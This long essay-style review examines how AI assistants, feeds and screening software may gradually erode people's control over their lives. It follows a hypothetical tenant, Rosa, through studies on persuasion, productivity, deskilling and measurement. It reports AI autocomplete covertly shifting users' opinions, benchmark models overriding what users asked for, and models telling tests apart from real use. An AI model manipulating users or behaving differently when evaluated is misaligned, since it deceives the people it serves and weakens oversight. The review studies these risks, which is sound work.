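*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two newer experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 people in all. In the first, the suggestions favoured standardised testing in schools. People who saw them ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without AI. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. Another group, who read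 a list of the AI's arguments before writing unaided, shifted less, so new information can't explain the whole shift.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's views weeks in advance on the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Participants who had AI help moved towards the AI's positions, while the control group did not. Warning people about the bias before they wrote made no difference, nor did telling them afterwards. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

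Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people who watched replays of their own writing sessions, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared about two seconds after writers paused, often before they had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then spent their effort judging the suggested idea and building on it. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. They did control the wording, but the AI had often supplied the topic. Rosa, for example, meant to tell her brother about her bookkeeping course. She can delete "winding down" and still write the rest of her email about whether to retire.

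The survey questions may exaggerate how little people noticed. "Balanced and reasonable" combines two judgements, and someone might find a suggestion one-sided but reasonable. A shift of less than half a point is also easy to miss, whatever caused it. The researchers hid the slant on purpose, which fits the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, so these assistants were not benign. An ordinary assistant would probably have a weaker slant and influence people less, though its slant would also be harder to detect. Nobody yet knows whether the shifts last for months or grow with repeated use.

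Warnings also work in some settings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found that in medical decisions, stressing how often the AI was wrong, more than how often it was right, made people less likely to follow its mistakes and pick up its biases. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they see it as politically biased. Warnings may work better in these settings because a chatbot's argument or a medical recommendation clearly comes from someone else, so people know what to be suspicious of. The source is less obvious when an AI completes a sentence they have started. The experiments did not compare these settings directly, so this explanation is a guess.

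### Misjudging what a tool does

Skilled people have also misjudged how a tool affected the time their work took, even though time is easier to measure than opinions, including one's own. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers brought 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

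Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards the developers still estimated that AI had cut the time by 20%. Experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers reported the measured times themselves, so they had recorded the evidence against their own belief. But each of them did only about 15 tasks, of varying difficulty, and did each task once, so nobody could see how long the same task would have taken the other way. Rosa has the same problem whenever she asks whether her assistant helps, because she can only imagine how her week would have gone without it.

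The slowdown itself is out of date, because the developers used tools from early 2025. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers, and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

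Those refusals are relevant to Rosa's problem too. People have to do some of their work without a tool to find out what it does for them, and those who expect the most from it are the least willing to try. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The developer may well have been right that working with AI was faster, but was also avoiding the comparison that would have tested this.

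People can also be right that AI makes them faster but overestimate how much the extra speed is worth. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. It suspects that even the estimates of value are too high. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group it examined, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also looked at the two most extreme cases in which the person's work was public, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain.

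Rosa could make the same mistake with job applications. If she used to send two letters in an evening and now sends ten, she will feel five times as productive. But if employers give such letters less weight and she still gets one interview a month, she has no more control over finding work than before.

This evidence concerns speed and value, so it doesn't show that people lose control without noticing. The trial also had only 16 participants, and someone could just as easily underrate a tool as overrate it. But developers are used to estimating how long work takes, and these developers had recently worked under both conditions. If they could be wrong about the direction of the effect, Rosa's impression that she still runs her own life is weak evidence that she does.

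### Steps too small to matter

Suppose Rosa does keep count. She reads her news feed for two hours a week in January, and six minutes longer each week after that. By the formula used earlier for her ten free hours, the value of her week rises until she reaches five hours, after 30 weeks, and then falls. Even after 60 weeks, another six minutes lowers that value only from 4.24 to 4.22. She can see that her reading time will keep growing, but six minutes hardly seems a reason to close the app tonight.

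In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined an extreme version of this predicament. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he can stay at his current setting or go up by one, and he receives $10,000 each time he goes up, but he can never go back down.

The increases are so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. In the first week he can have $10,000 for no noticeable pain, so he takes it. He has the same reason to accept the same offer every week after that, so he ends up at setting 1,000 with $10 million, in such pain that he would gladly give all the money back to return to 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it, yet he prefers the first to the last. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, he can even try out different settings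 each week, so he knows what is coming.

A natural reply is that some of his choices must have been mistakes. If the steps together do more harm than good, and the harms and benefits add up, at least one step must do more harm than good. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested that he could find it by trying each setting many times and describing how it feels. If he calls one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time, that is evidence of a real difference, even though he can't feel it on any one occasion. At some point the extra pain will no longer be worth $10,000. This reply works well for Rosa's feed, where each extra six minutes beyond five hours does her slightly more harm than good.

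Tenenbaum and Raffman argue in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that some cases have no turning point. Suppose every cigarette carries the same independent chance of causing cancer, say 1 in 100,000. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years smokes 292,000 cigarettes and has about a 95% chance of getting cancer. But each cigarette gives the same pleasure for the same tiny risk, so if one is worth smoking, every other one is too. The standard theory of rational choice therefore seems to allow only always smoking or never smoking, even though it seems reasonable to smoke a few and then quit.

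Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book, which don't succeed or fail at any definite moment. An author could spend any single hour reading the newspaper instead of working and still finish her book. But if she reads the newspaper whenever she would prefer to, she won't finish. They argue that she is required to work on the book enough over the whole period, but that at any given moment she is only permitted, not required, to work on it when she would prefer the newspaper. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even though no single choice in it was, which they call "top-down irrationality".

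Becoming a bookkeeper is also a vague project. On this view, Rosa is right that nothing requires her to close the feed tonight, and she could say the same tomorrow. Her project still gives her a good reason to close it on any evening, and requires her to do so often enough to finish the course. Because it never requires her to stop on a particular evening, she may notice the drift and still not change what she does.

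A person can set a definite point at which to notice a gradual loss of control by choosing a minimum in advance, such as studying for five hours a week whatever else happens. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, since four hours and fifty minutes would do almost as well. On any given evening she can argue for an exception, and she will have to refuse most exceptions without being able to show that any one of them would have mattered.

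Philosophers still disagree about the puzzle. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. He warns that such cases may be versions of the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. If so, they would give us no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice, though Rosa would still need a stopping point.

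Her position is easier than the self-torturer's in one way, because she can cut her reading back to two hours next week. But he can turn the dial to 0 for a moment and feel what he has given up, and she can't go back to living as she did last January for just an afternoon. If she kept a diary of how she spends her time, she could compare this week with the first one instead of with last week.

### Wants that shrink to fit

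A diary of hours won't help if Rosa no longer wants what she has lost. The philosopher Jon Elster examined this possibility in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit the available options. He distinguished them from wants that people change deliberately, as when someone decides to care less about money and works at it for years. The fox stops wanting the grapes without intending to, and he mistakes the change for a judgement about the grapes.

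Suppose that in January Rosa has four goals: a bookkeeping job, a flat in the town centre, a full shift without knee pain and a regular dinner with her brother. She achieves the last two. Over the year, screening software keeps rejecting her applications and rents in the centre rise beyond her means. By December she has stopped wanting the job or the flat, and thinks both were rather foolish ideas. If she were surveyed in both months about how many of her goals she achieves, her score would rise from two out of four to two out of two, although nothing has become easier for her. She might sincerely describe the same improvement to a friend.

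Repeated rejection can make her stop wanting to work, just as messages in her feed could have, but without anyone telling her what she should want. Without that desire, she also loses the frustration that might have led her to ask what had happened.

An obvious objection is that people have to adapt. Someone who kept longing for everything out of reach would be miserable, and being able to drop a goal is part of controlling one's life. Rosa might also have learned from her course that she finds bookkeeping dull, which would be a good reason to give it up.

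Elster suggested that restoring the lost option can help distinguish the two kinds of change. If the library offered Rosa an interview and she found that she wanted the job after all, her earlier indifference had probably been an adaptation to being shut out. If she turned it down and was glad, she had more likely changed her mind for reasons of her own. The test can fail because a year of rejection could leave her too discouraged to accept a job she would enjoy. It also requires an offer, which the screening software may prevent her from receiving.

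## Why tests and regulators miss it too

Rosa can observe only her own life, while researchers and regulators can follow thousands of people for years. But few studies have all four things needed to detect a loss of control: a way to measure control, a comparison group without the system, enough time for the loss to build up, and a way to trace the loss to a cause.

### Testing the assistant instead of the person

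Sturgeon and colleagues built HumanAgencyBench to test whether AI assistants behave in ways that support people's agency. A language model wrote 500 simulated user messages for each of six behaviours. The researchers sent all 3,000 messages to each of 25 models, and another language model marked every reply out of ten, taking off points for listed faults.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
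|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Weighs an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, against money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
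| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

In the learning tests, models typically explained the whole solution and then stated the answer, though the user had asked them not to. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the assistants people use in late 2026.

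People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, their agreement with one another was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The marking model's scores matched the average human rating better (0.58), so they are fairly consistent, but they depend on a contested idea of good behaviour.

More basically, the benchmark tests one assistant reply and doesn't measure what happens to a person. An assistant could ask Rosa excellent questions before every cover letter and score full marks, yet after a year she might still be unable to write one without it. Sturgeon and colleagues call the benchmark a diagnostic tool and discourage developers from treating it as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise. They suggest longer conversations and randomised trials as next steps.

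Testing before release is also becoming less reliable. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), models now distinguish tests from real use more often. But even if a model behaved identically in both, a pre-release test could miss a loss of users' control over their lives that develops later, as they come to rely on the model more.

### How long a study has to run

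Suppose researchers had a good measure of control, scored from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 15 points between people. Suppose also that using a certain system lowered a person's score by 0.1 points a week. This rate is invented, since nobody has measured the real one.

Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At the conventional 5% significance level, they need about 16/d² people in each group, where d is the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation. After four weeks the gap is 0.4 points and the standard deviation is 15, so they need 16/(0.4/15)², or about 22,500 people per group.

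| Length of study | Gap between groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.4 points | 22,500 |
| 13 weeks | 1.3 points | 2,131 |
| 26 weeks | 2.6 points | 533 |
| 1 year | 5.2 points | 134 |
| 2 years | 10.4 points | 34 |

Doubling the length of the study cuts the number of people needed to a quarter. Measuring everyone's control at the start also helps, because researchers can then allow for differences that were already there. If starting scores had a correlation of 0.8 with later ones, the four-week study would need about 8,100 people per group, still far more than most academic trials recruit. A four-week trial with 100 people per group and no starting measurement could reliably detect only a loss of about 6 points or more, 15 times the expected gap, so we would learn very little if it found no loss.

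Large online platforms have more than enough users to put 22,500 people in each test group within hours. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. But they measure things like clicks, return visits and revenue, and they learn nothing about users' control over their own lives because they don't ask about it.

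### Finding people to compare

The two-year study needs only 34 people per group, but the comparison group must not use the system during that time. If its members use the system half as much as the other group, the gap shrinks to 5.2 points and the study needs 134 people per group. If both groups end up using it equally, the gap disappears, even if everyone has lost a lot of control.

Random assignment doesn't fully solve this, because what one group does can affect the other. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) notes that it is hard to keep users in the two groups from interacting. This can make a harmful system look helpful. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns five of the ten people in the earlier example to delegate. Those five end up at −1 and the others at −5. The researcher would find that delegating leaves people 4 points better off, although all ten are worse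 off than if nobody had delegated.

The same could happen in Rosa's building. A trial might give half the tenants the chat line and find that they get small repairs done faster. If the company then closed the office, both groups would lose it, so the loss wouldn't appear in the comparison. Researchers could detect the loss by comparing whole buildings, some with the chat line and some without. They would need more tenants, since those in the same building tend to have similar experiences, and landlords willing to take part.

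Averages can also hide losses. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others and little or no difference for the rest. If a feed lowered half its users' control scores by 5 points and raised the other half's by 5, the average would not change. Researchers can look at subgroups separately, but if they check enough of them, chance alone will make some look harmed.

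### Approving systems one at a time

Suppose a regulator tests each system separately and approves any that leaves a person with at least half of her options. In the earlier example, the screening tool and the rent software would both pass, even though together they left Rosa with no workable combination of a job and a nearby flat.

An investigator who later switches the systems off one at a time can also be misled. Suppose the screening tool had ruled out jobs in the town centre for Rosa, and the rent software had then priced her out of flats there, leaving her with four of her eight combinations. Without the screening tool, she could get a job in the centre but still couldn't afford a flat there. Without the rent software, she could afford the flat but still couldn't get the job. She would have four combinations either way, so the investigator might conclude that neither system had harmed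 her, even though together they had removed four.

A trial could find the total effect with two groups, one with both systems and one with neither, but it wouldn't show which system to change. Finding that out would take a group for each combination of systems. Rosa deals with five systems, which makes 32 combinations. At 34 people per group, a two-year trial would need nearly 1,100 people, and the researchers would have to persuade employers and landlords to treat them differently at random.

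Without a trial, causes are harder to separate. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both.

Regulators who sort systems into risk classes have a similar problem. Paz argues that a system that seems low-risk alone can produce high-risk results as part of a longer chain of decisions, and that companies may split up or rebrand products to avoid stricter rules. The white paper recommends mapping how decisions affect one another and simulating new rules before adopting them. Such a map would help in Rosa's case, but someone would need the records to make it.

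At present, nobody holds all of these records. An employer can check its own rejection rate, but that may stay the same when it starts using the same model as others. Rosa knows the result of each application, but not the reasons for it. Her assistant may have records of her job and flat searches, but not of other people's. A public body could combine the records of many employers and landlords if it had the legal power to demand them, but a regulator responsible only for employment or only for housing would see only part of them.

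### What experts expect and companies disclose

Without measurements, researchers have asked experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers, over three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Of the 272 experts, 127 said they had expertise in loss of human agency.

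On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including this one, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps to reduce it. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. These figures summarise the experts' beliefs and don't measure how much control anyone has lost. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and the researchers accept that these experts may be more worried than others.

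The scale also fits this risk badly because its ten kinds of harm, which include injury, financial loss and loss of privacy, don't include loss of control over one's own life. One expert justified a rating for loss of agency partly by citing financial losses of over $10,000, and another by citing suicides linked to relying on AI for emotional support. Rosa could lose most of her options without either happening. The closely related risk of overreliance ranked eighth when experts chose their top concerns but only 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have been weighing concerns the scale doesn't fully capture, or that risks outside their own field came to mind more easily.

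Bengio and colleagues summarised existing research with guidance from over 100 experts. They list risks to human autonomy and effects on the labour market as the two systemic risks from general-purpose AI. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. They cover only AI that can do many kinds of task, which includes Rosa's assistant but probably not the specialised software that sets her rent.

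Companies know more about their own systems than outsiders do, but few discuss this risk in public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 companies: the world's 100 largest by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. A language model classified passages that mentioned AI risks, and people checked its classifications. Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged loss of human agency, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. None of the randomly chosen companies acknowledged loss of agency, which gives an estimate of 0.4% for the largest 1,000, with a plausible upper limit of about 3%.

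This measures only what companies publish. A company may be managing the risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was publicly listed when it was drawn up.

Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report risks in a standard way, including extra risks relevant to their sector or role in AI. They point to climate reporting as a precedent. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Emissions can be measured in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for people's control over their lives, so reporting would probably work better if companies reported something countable, such as the share of rejected applications that a person had reviewed.

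### Holdouts, audits and shared data

A platform can get both a longer test and a comparison group from a long-running holdout, in which it keeps a small random group of users on an old version while everyone else gets the updates. This can reveal a combined effect that separate tests miss. Suppose a platform makes 500 changes in a year and each lowers users' control by 0.01 points. It would need 36 million people per group to detect one such change, but only 144 per group to detect the combined loss of 5 points.

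Facebook ran a narrower holdout, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality checks, such as those against clickbait. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users were more active than others by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. A short test would have favoured the version that did worse in the end, even by the company's own standards.

As the same example shows, people in a holdout may go without protections that everyone else gets. The company also gives up whatever it would have earned from updating that group, and its engineers have to maintain an old version. Surveying a few hundred people about how much control they have would add little expense. But a holdout would only show what had changed since the old version. If the feed was already taking too much of Rosa's time, both groups would have that problem. A holdout would also miss any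 effects on bystanders, who aren't users.

Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that many audits use made-up prompts and systems with no memory, so they can miss harms that appear only once a system has adapted to someone. Audits of ongoing interaction would instead track what happens between a person and a system over months. Cha wants users and communities to be able to report harm as it happens, but warns that reporting can mean unpaid work and a loss of privacy, especially for people in marginalised groups.

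Cha's proposal covers harms that people can identify themselves, so it wouldn't catch a loss that Rosa hasn't noticed. An auditor could also track how often she rejects the assistant's advice, or how often she starts a letter without it. These records could reveal growing reliance even if she didn't notice it, but not whether it was bad for her. They could also expose months of conversations about her health and her brother. Her own device could do the counting and send the auditor only the totals, which would reduce that risk but make the results harder to check.

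Access to companies' data would help most with harms that involve several systems. Researchers could count the people whom every employer rejects, as Bommasani and colleagues did for a single vendor, and then check how many of them could afford to live near the jobs still open to them. This would require linking records of each person's work, home and perhaps health in one file, which no single company holds now. If the file leaked, it could harm those people more than the software did. Secure research facilities can lower the risk, but somebody has to pay for them, and companies may object that their data contains trade secrets.

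### Whether a harm this hard to measure could be large

Researchers need 22,500 people per group to find a loss of 0.4 points on a 100-point scale at four weeks. A sceptic would be right that a loss this small would hardly affect anyone's life, and the disagreement is over whether it keeps growing after that.

Evidence from industry partly supports the sceptic. The experts at the workshop largely agreed that an effect seldom changes direction between the short and the long run. In 200 Netflix experiments, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months 95% of the time. Some effects also fade. A notification badge at Pinterest raised daily users by 7% at first, but later by only 2.5%. If the loss of control levelled off at 1 point, a study would need 3,600 people per group to detect it, and few people would mind it.

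But other effects grow, as when the music service Pandora experimentally changed how many advertisements people heard and found that the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. All these results also concern business measures. If a feed steadily raises viewing time for two years, the company's measure never changes direction, whether or not users still spend their evenings as they meant to. Li and colleagues argue that difficulty in measuring gradual harms isn't evidence that they are absent, though it isn't evidence that they exist either.

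A large enough trial could settle much of this for people who choose to use an assistant or a feed. With 2,000 people in each group for two years, researchers could estimate the average difference in control to within about 0.9 points. A result near zero would mean the sceptic was right about the average user, provided the measure was sound and the comparison group had not used the assistant or feed. A result near 10 would mean the early losses had kept adding up.

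Applicants and tenants can't choose whether a company uses software on them, so researchers would need to compare places. If employers and landlords in some towns adopted the software years before those in others, researchers could check whether more people in the early towns ended up without a job they could get and an affordable home nearby. They could then check whether the same thing happened in the later towns after the software was adopted there.

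## Why lost control is hard to recover

Suppose a trial establishes that Rosa's assistant has reduced her control over her life, and its developer fixes the fault the same day. She stops losing control, but the fix, like the caps and resets described earlier, doesn't restore what she has already lost. To recover it, she may have to relearn a task, find an alternative that still exists, or persuade other people to change with her.

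Recovery may be harder than Oberman's model of advice suggests. In the model, at the fading rate used earlier, Rosa's reliance falls by 5% a round once the messages stop building it, so it halves in about 14 rounds. But the model assumes that her own decisions are still as good as they were before she had an assistant. Oberman lists this as a limitation, because people get worse at things they no longer do.

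### Skills after a few minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, with 1,222 people in the United States, that tested how well people work after losing an AI assistant. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, and about half of them could ask an assistant for help with the first 12. The assistant already had every solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

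People who previously had access to the assistant solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more of them (20% compared with 11%). Liu and colleagues treat skipping as giving up, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

This trial probably exaggerated the gap. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who had the assistant could pass by asking it, even if they struggled with fractions. As a result, the researchers excluded 43 people from the control group and only six from the assistant group.

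The second trial, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on easy problems beforehand. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which was removed at the same time as the assistant. The gap in problems solved was smaller, at 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Both gaps were larger in a third trial, on reading comprehension.

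In the second trial, the people who did worst afterwards were those who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers.

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Problems solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% |
| Had no assistant (control group) | 277 | 77% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The people in the third row, who ignored the assistant, did better than the control group, although neither group had help. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had scored similarly on the easy problems. Some of the difference between answers and hints may have the same cause, so these results don't establish that only answers are harmful.

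The control group had also practised on 11 problems, while many of the other participants had practised on few or none. The trials therefore measure the effect of missed practice as well as any loss of skill or motivation. Each session lasted 10 to 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

### Skills after months of help

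*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors over a longer period. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

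The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, the figure was 22.4%. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This is worrying because missed adenomas can lead to cancer, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. Nobody had randomly assigned doctors to work with AI. Poland also suspended its national screening programme shortly after the software arrived, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period as in the first, and the new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

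The results on days with AI add to this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, compared with the 28.4% they had found earlier without the software. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, but Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the software made up for only part of a real decline. If so, earlier trials may have overstated its benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already weakened.

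In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be reallocating skill instead of losing it. For example, a doctor who trusts the software to spot growths can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall. They warned that this reallocation becomes dangerous if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Budzyń study.

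More recent evidence is reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy.

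Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But they didn't measure how the Norwegian doctors performed unaided during the AI period, so we can't tell whether those doctors lost a skill and regained it or never lost it. The margin of error for the experienced group is also wide enough to include a lasting fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish decline.

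A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection either, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered one centre, and some of the software's developers were on the research team. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found better later results among doctors who had trained with AI, though they studied only six.

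People who have practised a skill for decades probably don't lose it for good after a few months of help. Rosa could write a decent job application for years before she had an assistant, so she could probably do it again after a few clumsy attempts. Bookkeeping is different because she is still learning it. If the assistant does her course exercises, she will have no skill to recover and will have to start from the beginning.

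### When the alternative has gone

A person can keep a skill but have nowhere to use it. Thailand was once full of canals, and families travelled and carried their rice along them by boat. Around 1970, builders filled in major canals to make roads. The social critic Ivan Illich used this in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) as an example of what he called a radical monopoly.

An ordinary monopoly limits people to one brand. If only one company sells soft drinks, thirsty people can still drink water. A radical monopoly exists when one type of product takes over a need and shuts out what people used to do for themselves. Cars have a radical monopoly in a city where nobody can get around on foot, and more competition between car makers doesn't help people who want to walk.

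Illich also described how funeral homes took over burials in Mexico. At first they had trouble finding customers, because families still knew how to bury their dead. During the 1960s the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and began selling packages that included the coffin and the service. Politicians then began to make using funeral homes compulsory. Even families that still knew how to bury their dead would soon have had no place to do it themselves.

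Illich's figures on housing show how hard it is to prove such a case. In 1945, owners had built, or taken full responsibility for building, 32% of the single-family homes in Massachusetts. By 1970 the figure was 11%, although tools and materials had improved. Illich blamed building codes, mortgage rules, unions and markets. But some people may have preferred to buy a finished house, and the percentages don't distinguish them from people who wanted to build but couldn't.

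Rosa's building shows how an alternative can disappear and stay gone, even if many people want it back. Suppose the building has 100 tenants. The company closes the staffed office if fewer than 30 of them use it, and will reopen it only if at least 50 commit to using it. After the chat line opens, the number of tenants using the office falls from 35 to 25, so the office closes. A year later, the chat line has annoyed so many tenants that 40 would use the office. That many users would have kept it open, but the company won't reopen it for fewer than 50.

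The difference between 30 and 50 could come from the cost of reopening the office. Suppose the office costs $3,000 a month to run, and each tenant who uses it is worth $100 a month to the company, perhaps because she is less likely to move out. The office then breaks even with 30 users. To reopen it, the company would also have to spend $24,000 on refitting the room and training staff. To recover that within a year, it would need another $2,000 a month, or 20 more users.

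The company would also find it harder to see what tenants want. While the office was open, the manager could count visitors. Once it has closed, the records show only that every tenant uses the chat line.

London Underground closed nearly all its ticket offices in 2015, after most passengers had switched to machines and smart cards. Staff moved into the ticket halls, where passengers could still ask them for help. A new mayor ordered a review the following year, but the offices stayed closed.

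### When leaving alone doesn't help

Sometimes an alternative still exists but doesn't help a person who switches to it alone. Suppose Rosa's tenants' group posts all its news on an app whose feed keeps her up at night. If she deletes the app, she won't hear when the heating will be off. She would be happier if the whole group went back to notices in the lobby, but as long as the others use the app, she is better off staying on it.

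*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured this problem in money. The researchers asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew their answers could determine real offers, so they had a reason to be honest.

| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
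|---|---|---|
| The user quits alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The user quits, and researchers ask the other participants on campus to quit too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| The user and all the other participants on campus quit | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to quit by herself but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. This can be true even if she likes the videos just as much in both cases, because she misses much less when her friends aren't still talking about things she hasn't seen. Among people who wished the platform didn't exist but still used it, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

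In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual method of measuring a product's value to people would count only the $55. This method takes everyone else's use as given, so it leaves out the harm to people who don't use the product. A company can even increase demand by making things worse for non-users, for instance by hiding comments from people without an account.

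Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Only 46% of Instagram users would have paid anything to get rid of the platform, so a ban would have gone against what many of them wanted. Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it when the researchers asked them directly. Students may care more than older people about keeping up with their friends. Some of the researchers have founded a company that helps groups take breaks from social media together, so they have a stake in the result.

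The experiment measured how much people value the platforms, not how much control they have, but it does show why being free to leave can be of little use. Each participant could have deleted the app in a minute, but could not have got her friends to delete it too. The same difficulty arises with delegation when anyone who holds out alone would fall behind competitors.

### Practising without the assistant

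The obvious remedy for declining skills is to do some of the work unaided. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. The records would at least make it possible to notice a decline before an emergency exposed it.

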